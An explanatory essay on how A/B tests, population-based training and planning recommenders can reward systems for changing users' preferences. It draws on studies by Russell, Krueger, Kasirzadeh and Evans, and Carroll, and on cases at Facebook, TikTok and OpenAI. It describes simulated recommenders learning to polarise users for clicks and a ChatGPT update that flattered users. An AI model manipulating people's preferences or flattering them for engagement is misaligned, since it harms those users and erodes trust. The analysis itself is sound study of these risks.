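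Offline trials need no live users, but they are a poor substitute for live tests. In a separate Kuaishou study, agents combined ideas from published papers into 214 experiments, and 104 of them beat a simplified version of the company's model on public data. Kuaishou tested 22 on live users. Five had positive results, and two were good enough to launch.

How much guardrails restrain the search depends on how a company enforces them. YouTube includes them in the online agent's written instructions, and engineers check the metrics afterwards. NetEase enforces its offline guardrails with ordinary code, which rejects any candidate that breaks one, however high its main score. Kuaishou's *AgentX* weighs several business goals in a combined score. It blocks changes that do severe damage, but refers those with a moderate loss on a guardrail to a person, who can approve them if the gain is large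 enough.

Agents can't make users react faster either. A model may train in hours, but people still take weeks or months to change their habits or to leave. The strategies in *A/B Agent* were each tested on live users for only one or two days, and YouTube's online agent reconsiders its candidates every day. A search this fast favours changes whose benefits appear within days, including any benefits that come from quick shifts in what users want.

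## How selection on outcomes can reward changing the user

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that software can learn to change what people want because doing so gets more clicks. The argument in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) goes roughly like this:

1. A system that maximises clicks does better with people whose clicks it can predict.
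2. Some people are easier to predict than others. Russell's example is people with more extreme political views.
3. The content a system shows people can make them easier to predict.
4. A system that learns to maximise clicks will therefore learn to change people in that direction.

Predictability matters because the system has to pick an item before it knows what the user wants. It can reliably serve someone who wants a cooking clip every evening, but it will pick the wrong clip about half the time for someone who wants cooking on half of all evenings and football on the others, in no particular order. Predictability isn't enough, though, since a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) avoids this problem by focusing on how easy preferences are to satisfy. It suggests that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them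 easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda already do.

The conclusion also requires a learner that takes later clicks into account. Suppose a user opens an app ten times. The clip that suits them best today has a 0.30 chance of a click each time. Clips from an unfamiliar genre have a 0.20 chance at first, but after three of them the user has a taste for the genre, and the chance rises to 0.40. The expected clicks over ten visits are:

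$$10 \times 0.30 = 3.0 \qquad\qquad 3 \times 0.20 + 7 \times 0.40 = 3.4$$

Changing the user brings in more clicks overall, but a learner that counts only the next click compares 0.30 with 0.20 and never shows the new genre. A learner that plans ahead adds up the rewards from later visits, usually with a discount factor, γ, that makes distant rewards count for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

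If γ is 0, the learner is myopic. In this example, changing the user pays only if γ is above about 0.84.

A myopic learner can still change people by accident. In the online discussion *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, a participant asked whether training would still produce a model that shows as much extreme political content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, any radicalisation of users is a by-product of the search for clicks, like the colour of the marbles in Sober's toy.

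### Selection in place of foresight

Most models in a feed predict what the user will do next, but Krueger and colleagues showed how Russell's argument could still apply to them. Even if every learner is myopic, a process that selects among learners by their results can favour those whose behaviour improves later results.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" studies changes in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. If engineers train a crash-warning system on summer driving and drivers then use it in winter, the weather causes the shift in its data. If drivers heed its warnings and crash less often, the system itself has caused the shift, which in this case is its purpose.

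A feed can cause such a shift by changing who uses it or by changing what a given kind of user clicks on. Only the second supports claim (b), that feeds change people.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it wouldn't. A feed that predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away unpredictable users, but this incentive is hidden from a model that receives no information about how its choices affect who comes back. Adding an outer loop that compares results over a longer period can reveal it. Even then, a learner may not act on the incentive, perhaps because it has too little data or can gain more by predicting better.

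The researchers often prefer to hide the incentive to change people rather than reward a system for keeping them the same, because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

### A game against one's own past

To find out when an incentive becomes revealed, the researchers built two very simple tests. One adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In this version, a learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

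| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move but lowers the next move's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per move, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like showing the unfamiliar genre in the earlier example, where the feed gets fewer clicks today but more later.

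The researchers set γ to 0, so the learner was supposed to maximise only its current reward. It passed the test if it mostly defected. If it mostly cooperated, it had exploited a delayed effect it was meant to ignore.

In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable on the next step. A learner fails if it makes a worse prediction now to make its later task easier. Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests.

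The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of the best-performing 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a learner adjusts after each result.

In the prisoner's dilemma test, the outer loop ranked learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. A steady cooperator scores 0 on that step and a steady defector scores −1/2, so the cooperator's copies spread. The inner loop pushed each learner towards defecting, but in large populations selection often outweighed this effect and the learners cooperated. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to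 copy it.

Selection could favour cooperation even when the interval was a single step, which seems too short to reward foresight. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it tends to collect the higher rewards in the bottom row of the table. A learner that switches to defecting gains half a point once, then its reward falls to −1/2 if it keeps defecting.

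Two further experiments separated the effect of time from the effect of this correlation. The first used a different outer loop, which maximised the total reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. The second tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each possible move, with γ at 0 and no outer loop. It failed to behave myopically in 10 of 30 runs, though only after the researchers gave it a specially chosen starting point. An outer loop is therefore one way to reveal the hidden incentive, but a learner without one may not behave myopically even when γ is 0.

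### A simulated news site

The researchers next simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks one of the available articles. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

What the recommender puts on top changes the user. If a user of type x sees an article of type ŷ at the top, the simulation updates that type's loyalty to the site, g, and its interest in such articles, W:

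$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y} \qquad\qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + 0.003$$

People who like the top article become more likely to return, and everyone becomes more interested in its topic. The simulation then rescales each user type's interests, so growing interest in one topic makes the others relatively weaker. The rule for interests is a crude version of the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after repeated exposure.

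Twenty learners each trained in their own copy of this world. The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which ranked the learners by prediction accuracy every ten steps and copied the best four over the worst four. They repeated the comparison in 20 trials, using matching random seeds so that each pair of runs began alike.

With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster. User interests also drifted faster and ended up further from where they started, and the mix of users changed sooner. In a typical run, one type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

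A recommender might change people more just because it is more accurate, so the researchers compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners under population-based training still caused more drift than ordinary learners above 60% accuracy, but less below it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can make use of the incentive.

This simulation shows that, if recommendations change people, an outer loop can make the changes faster and larger. It can't show that recommendations do change people, because the researchers wrote that effect into its rules. The results held only when the site began with a roughly even mix of users and loyalty changed faster than interests.

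### Rotating learners between users

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. In the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner that cooperates then loses half a point, while the next learner to arrive gains a full point. Cooperating therefore helps a rival, so the outer loop should be less likely to copy learners that do it.

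This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners, with some exceptions when populations were small and intervals were short. Ten learners with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the simulated news site, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift caused by population-based training, and it made learning harder for systems without an outer loop. The researchers think this is because the copies of the site become less alike as their users change. The best article for users in one copy may be a poor choice in another, so a learner that keeps moving between copies has trouble learning what to show.

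### From the simulation to A/B tests

The parallel with A/B testing is an inference from how the two procedures work, since Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B testing in companies. The learners correspond to versions of a feed, the interval to the length of a test, and copying to a launch. Each version keeps its own users throughout a test, as each learner had its own copy of the news site, so if a version changes its users and they then watch more, the increase counts toward that version's result.

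Russell's premise about predictability matters less in A/B tests on business metrics. The news site ranked learners by accuracy, so changing users improved a learner's rank only if it made their clicks easier to predict. A company that judges versions by watch time will reward any change in users that makes them watch more, even if their choices become less predictable.

Reassigning users during a test would work somewhat like context swapping. In the earlier example of feeds A and B, people who had used A for a week watched 100 minutes with A the next week, or 101 minutes if they moved to B, while people who stayed on B watched 103. Suppose the company instead draws new groups every week, so that half of each group used B the week before. The result then depends on how much people who have used B would watch after moving to A:

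| Test design | Minutes with A | Minutes with B | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stay in one group | 100 | 103 | 3 |
| New groups each week, and the new taste adds two minutes on either feed | 101 | 102 | 1 |
| New groups each week, and the new taste adds two minutes only on B | 100 | 102 | 2 |

If the taste makes people watch more on both feeds, reassignment cancels its effect, and only B's immediate one-minute advantage remains. If people can satisfy the taste only on B, the measured gain still includes half of the effect. Reassignment therefore weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't always remove it.

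Shared training data can weaken the incentive too. If B makes its users easier to predict, its models benefit only if they train on those users' data. When B has 1% of users and both versions train on everyone's logs, B's models learn almost entirely from people B hasn't changed. If each version instead trains only on its own group's data, B gets the full benefit of any changes it causes.

Longer tests strengthen the incentive to change users. Suppose watch time under a new version is 1% below the control group's for two weeks, while people get used to unfamiliar content, and 1% above it after that. The version loses a two-week test by 1% but wins an eight-week test by an average of 0.5%. Running a test long enough to catch clickbait therefore also allows more time for changes in users to improve a version's results, whether or not the users would welcome those changes.

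In one respect, A/B testing selects less strongly than population-based training, which copies the numbers a model has learned as well as its settings. After a launch, engineers typically keep retraining a feed's models on new logs, so mostly the design lasts, including the training targets and the weights in the value formula. Krueger and colleagues point to a similar limit in Bayesian optimisation, which can affect what a model learns only through the model's settings. A design that leads models to change users could still survive many launches, but the company would have to find it first.

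### Components that plan ahead

A feed can also contain components that account for the later effects of a recommendation without relying on an outer loop. Engineers build these components with reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose actions that maximise total reward over time. YouTube's ranking model accounts for later effects to a small degree, because it estimates longer-term value over a session.

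Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examine what such a component might learn. They trace a causal path from a recommendation to the user's interests, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. If changing the user's interests can increase the reward, the component may learn to change them. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect people's later preferences. This definition makes the thought experiment about extreme content precise enough to test in a simulation.

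They simulated users who each receive 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, begins with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a post from either other source. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. The researchers based this rule on studies of polarisation but simplified it heavily.

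In a simulation, a recommender trained using Q-learning that took future clicks into account learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the posts, it showed left-leaning users centrist and left-wing posts, which helped identify their politics. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing posts and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. It showed centrist users posts that matched their initial preferences, because the simulation gave it no useful way to polarise them. It used the same strategies on four kinds of user that weren't in the training.

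If the recommender showed the strong left user only left-wing posts, it would get 12 clicks on average. If it instead raised the user's chance of clicking to the 0.75 maximum by the halfway point, it would get 11.25 clicks from the last 15 posts, plus those from the first half.

The manipulation added little reward overall, though. The researchers also tried a simple strategy that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with the most successful one. It got a similar number of clicks. It would also polarise users a little, since about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because Q-learning consistently settled on manipulation when a less manipulative strategy was nearly as good. A noisy A/B test might not detect the difference between the two strategies. If the gain from changing users is that small,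 selection between versions may be too weak to favour manipulation, even when a planning component would find it.

They also criticise the earlier experiments by Krueger and colleagues for using learners unlike the reinforcement learning systems that platforms were adopting. Their own simulation used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. They say an experiment with the neural-network version would be more realistic. For a feed made up mostly of myopic predictors and changed through A/B tests, the experiments with an outer loop are arguably a closer match.

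### What a penalty on preference shifts costs

Carroll and colleagues simulated a recommender that plans ahead and tried to stop it from exploiting changes in its users. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users whose preferences were near either of two points on the circle chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to move towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, though they resisted moving too far from what they currently liked.

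The planning recommender drove users strongly towards one region of the circle. A myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

Because engagement alone doesn't register such shifts, the researchers added two measures. One values the same items by the user's original preferences, $u_0$. The other uses the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. They then trained a recommender to maximise the expected total of all three:

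$$\underbrace{u_t^T x_t}_{\text{engagement}} + \nu_1\,u_0^T x_t + \nu_2\,(u_t^{\text{rnd}})^T x_t$$

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the two added measures count, and the researchers gave all three terms equal weight. Content scores badly if people enjoy it only because the feed has changed them. The totals per simulated user were:

| Measure | Myopic | Planning | Planning with penalty |
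|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender got the most engagement, but its users were choosing items that had almost no value by their original preferences. The penalty raised that value to 6.21 but cut engagement by about 30%. The researchers describe this loss as slight, though it would be very large for a company that launches changes for gains of 0.05%.

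If a company trained a component with this penalty but still chose which versions to launch by engagement, then among otherwise similar versions, those with a weaker penalty would tend to win their tests. Engineers or software agents would then have a reason to keep reducing the penalty. To counter this, the company would need to include preference shifts in the launch decision, for example as a guardrail metric.

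That requires estimating preferences, which nobody can observe directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. It learned to infer preferences and to predict how they would change under a new recommender. Using its estimates, the researchers scored the penalised recommender at 14.87 and the unpenalised one at 8.91 on the sum of the three measures. The true figures were 16.05 and 6.33, so the estimates ranked the two correctly but made the unpenalised recommender look better than it was. The method also assumes that researchers know how preferences translate into choices, which would be difficult to establish for real people.

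*Constructive Alignment* proposes fixed limits in place of a penalty that engagement can outweigh. One limits how far a system may shift someone's preferences over a whole period, and another limits the shift in a single step. Where preferences can't be observed, it would compare people's choices in a fixed situation. Such limits could protect someone from rapid manipulation, but they could also block a change the person wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their penalty, which may count a harmless change against a feed because nobody listed it as safe.

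The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a planning recommender would have both the incentive and the ability to manipulate preferences. They say not every real feed will meet those conditions.

### How strong the links need to be

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, doubt that the evidence establishes a full feedback loop between feeds and their users. They divide the loop into three links: what people engage with affects what the feed shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. Studies have found each link in at least one setting, but the effects are often small or depend on the context. The studies also measure different things, so their results can't simply be joined together.

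The strength of a loop depends on the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose each of three links passes on 30% of a change, measured in comparable units. One trip around the loop then passes on only 2.7% of the original change, and even endless trips add less than 3% to it. If each link passed on 90%, one trip would pass on 73%, and the total change would eventually be about 3.7 times the original. Weak links therefore make a runaway loop unlikely. Stray and colleagues point out that real loops have other limits too. People have only so many hours to spend on an app, they hear from friends and family, and many feeds have rules that keep the content varied.

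Selection can favor changing users even without a runaway loop, as long as a version changes what some people want and they behave differently before the test ends. If a version gives 1% of its users a new taste that makes them watch 5% more during the test, average watch time rises by 0.05%. Wang and colleagues reported YouTube-wide gains of that size from some launches. A very large A/B test could detect an effect this small, but a survey of a few thousand people would probably miss it.

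A small change in tastes is only one of many things that affect the result. Faster loading or a better match with existing tastes may raise watch time much more, and engineers can probably find such improvements more easily. Chance can also outweigh a small effect in any one test. Stray and colleagues raise the possibility that recommendations have little effect on most people and a large effect on a few. An A/B test would include those few people's extra watch time in the average without showing that it came from them.

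They also stress that a feed's designers directly control only the link from what people engage with to what they see. The other links depend on psychology and on people's wider lives. This limits how much a company can change its users deliberately, but an outer loop of A/B tests can select for changes in users without anyone understanding the psychology.

The closest study on real users is the sleep-reminder experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. It followed people for two months and attributed the lasting rise in use to the recommender, not to changed tastes. As evidence, the researchers examined how the mix of videos changed after the campaign and how users who had previously seen more celebrity content differed from those who had seen less. They suggest that a recommender can be in an "inaction zone", where it gets too few responses to update its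 estimate of someone's interests until a campaign like this one produces more.

The experiment tested only one campaign, so it doesn't show which kinds of change tend to get launched. To test selection directly, a company could take a large set of past A/B tests and measure how much of each version's gain came from changes in its users, as Google did for search ads. It could then check how many of the winning versions would have lost without that part of their gain.

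## What company records show about Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT

Companies rarely explain publicly why they launched one version of a product and dropped another. Leaks, lawsuits and one company's account of its own mistake have exposed some of these decisions at Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The records show which numbers managers watched and what warnings they had. They are better evidence of how the outer loop works than of whether any version won by changing its users, because they don't separate those gains from others.

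### Facebook's points for interactions

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less through 2017. They also wrote fewer personal posts, and staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, September 2021) described this worry using internal documents. One data scientist later wrote that the company never really found out why the numbers had fallen, although the teams suspected professional video was crowding out posts from friends.

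Facebook responded with a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. It built the first version in just over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The company asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. The metric's weights therefore partly reflected how one user's response would change another user's behaviour, a change Facebook wanted.

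Metz gives these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz list different values for event replies but agree on the rest. A comment was significant if it had about five or more different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word comment from a stranger, whether insulting or sympathetic, earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the 1 point for a like with no discount.

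Facebook used a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI) to judge its own success and also arranged the feed to maximize it. A version that ranked posts by expected MSI therefore had an advantage in any test judged partly on MSI.

By the company's main measures, the change worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved, while time on the platform declined, as Mark Zuckerberg had predicted. According to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz describes, MSI also increased revenue and the time people spent looking at the News Feed. The two findings on time may refer to different measures or periods.

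Where MSI reduced the number of people using Facebook, the company adjusted it within months. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was mixing MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that MSI no longer helped increase sessions, the number of times people open the app. This fits Cunningham's view that leaders of such companies care most about retention and treat engagement as a way to increase it.

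### Publishers learn the weights

But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts now spread best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

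Facebook's researchers found some support for the complaint. One of them reported in a November 2018 memo that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative, and found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and upsetting news could attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other.

Political parties reported similar effects. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are firsthand accounts of how parties changed their work in response to the ranking, though parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices.

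An A/B test before launch would have missed most of the publishers' change in tone, because of the delayed adaptation that Zheng and Zhao describe. The change therefore can't have done much to help MSI win its first tests. It may have helped keep MSI in place later, if angrier posts kept drawing comments.

The documents contain much less about changes in readers. One employee wrote that their mother had become polarised. A May 2018 slideshow called "Is Ranking Good?" argues that ranking also changes behaviour slowly. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe it in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, alongside other documents that Gizmodo released. The slideshow's author accepted that people use Facebook less as soon as the company turns ranking off. But ranking also hides posts from friends whom users don't care about, so users have little reason not to add them.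 As friend lists fill with near-strangers, the author argued, people share fewer personal things. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the author was right, the effect would take far longer to appear than a typical test lasts.

### Removing one term from the formula

Facebook's value formula contained a term called downstream MSI. It raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that the post would get comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rank higher for one user because strangers were likely to react to it later.

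In early tests, weakening this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other kinds of content. After meeting Zuckerberg, she wrote in a memo that he was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI had become a guardrail metric for changes meant to reduce harm, so Facebook could reject a change that reduced harm if it also lowered MSI.

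The restriction to civic and health posts also had a practical weakness. An internal Facebook announcement, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, reports that the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. The team planned to test removing the downstream term for all posts there, slowing down posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, and showing reshares of reshares to fewer people. The experiment would cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries for a month, with a quarter of those users as the control group. The team listed MSI and sessions among its measures, alongside inflammatory content and misinformation. Listing sessions doesn't mean that a fall in them would have blocked the change. Facebook had already limited reshares of reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

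Facebook also changed the points for emoji reactions. At first, every reaction, including the angry face, was worth five likes. The company later cut the angry face to 1.5 points and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. In a proposal from July 2020, staff noted that they had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

Concern for its reputation could also lead the company to launch a feature. Instagram let people hide like counts even though a pilot hadn't improved teenagers' experience, and executives expected parents and the press to see the launch as a sign that the company cared. More often, the company seems to have put engagement first. In late 2020, Facebook employees built a model to demote posts that users considered bad for the world. According to an internal post leaked to the New York Times, the results were good except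 that people opened Facebook less often, and the team tried a different approach. Leaked records probably exaggerate how common these conflicts were, because people have little reason to leak records of changes that nobody objected to.

### What Facebook disputes

The documents show the weights, the gains in the company's metrics and the warnings from staff. The Journal went further in its headline, saying that Facebook had become angrier. The evidence for that is mostly staff opinions and accounts from publishers and political parties. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society, but the period measured followed clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise. Zuckerberg's condition about MSI comes from Stepanov's memo, so it is one employee's record of a meeting.

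Facebook rejected the Journal's account of its motives. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) wrote that the series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations". A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change" because the earlier ranking had also counted likes, comments and shares. She said the company had run three tests of different strengths before launch.

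Facebook conceded part of the criticism in August 2021, when it announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed their benefits. This supports the staff's diagnosis for political posts, but it doesn't show that ranking changed anyone's political views.

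### TikTok withholds a safeguard

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommender to break up long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or extreme dieting. Many of these videos don't break its rules, and a single one may be harmless, but a feed full of them might do harm. The company announced in December that it was testing ways to avoid such clusters, but not that 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, would stay on the old version as a control group.

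Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this in August 2026 from a confidential TikTok document under court seal. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the document, in which TikTok called its choice "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of daily active users. The test ran for up to a year, and TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky", according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026).

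TikTok wrote the document in March 2023, after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. It reviews the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide within a month after the company randomly placed them in the control group in January 2022. Of the 7,563 videos the teenager saw in the last two weeks, 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke them. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, adds that those rules cover content that normalises suicide or self-harm.

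One person's history can't show what the safeguard would have prevented, but comparing the two groups could at least show how much it reduced such content. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for that comparison in a letter that Blackburn's office (2026) published. They also asked which metrics TikTok had used, and whether it had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of its effect on growth. Without the answers, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard reduced engagement, or whether TikTok would have kept it if it did.

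Long holdouts have helped other companies find slow effects, but everyone in this one went without a safeguard for as long as it lasted, so the size of the group matters. Take a measure such as watch time and assume, as in the earlier example, that its standard deviation equals its average. With 15 million people in the control group and 135 million outside it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.027%. With 1.5 million in the control group, it is about 0.082%:

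$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{15{,}000{,}000}+\tfrac{1}{135{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.027\% \qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{1{,}500{,}000}+\tfrac{1}{148{,}500{,}000}} \approx 0.082\%$$

The smaller group would still be large enough to detect a change in watch time of about 0.16%. On these assumptions, withholding the safeguard from another 13.5 million people helps a company only if it wants to detect an even smaller effect. TikTok could also have left minors out, and the senators asked whether it had considered doing so.

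TikTok told Bloomberg that it was deeply committed to users' safety, especially teenagers', and continued to invest in finding and removing harmful content. In October 2026 New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit against the company. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep "the original experience" during its tests. TikTok denied that this makes the app less safe for them.

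The disagreement is partly about the baseline. The control group kept the feed that everyone had used before, so the test didn't make their feed worse, but it did leave them with less protection than other users had. The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok ran a different kind of test, using "ghost" and "placebo" experiments, on thousands of young users who had tried to switch on a safety feature (The News International, *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments*, 2026). If the allegation is true, the defence that users simply kept the original experience is weaker, because these users had asked for the protection.

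### ChatGPT learns to flatter

ChatGPT doesn't rank items in a feed, but OpenAI improves it through a similar pair of loops. In the inner loop, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights matter much like those in a value formula. In the outer loop, OpenAI compares candidate models using fixed tests, expert judgement and A/B tests on a small share of users.

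On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

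Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a frank answer a lead of 0.5 points over a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.2 points towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.3, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training starts to favour it. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have found the frank answer ahead in every test.

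Of the three cases, this update is the clearest example of a fault caused by a combination of changes. Facebook staff could point to a single term or weight and propose removing it, but OpenAI described a problem that none of its changes had shown alone. However, OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to a simpler cause, which was giving too much weight in training to conversations that users had liked. The two accounts are compatible, because a weight is too large only in relation to the other signals.

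OpenAI launched the combination after testing it. The company had made many candidate versions and tried a handful on users. Four employees told the Times that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI's other checks also looked good, because its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH and felt that it was off. OpenAI says some testers called the model slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times, however, that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, OpenAI had to choose between the experts' unease and the good results from its test with users, and it launched the model because of those results.

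Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a café for soggy cereal was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. That version, called GG, dated from March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The Times reports that OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding.

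HH could have won without changing users' tastes, because most people already enjoy praise and may return more often to a model that offers more of it. Some users may also have formed a habit of talking to it, but a daily return figure can't separate habit from enjoyment of praise. The published results also don't show how much of HH's advantage came from flattery rather than its other improvements.

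The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of them died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the period these cases cover. In an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because struggling people use it more, but the finding is still a reason not to treat every extra visit as a benefit.

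### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results are good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some users and said it would give more weight to experts' impressions of a model. In work on feeds, such checks are called guardrails, and some of OpenAI's depend on human judgement.

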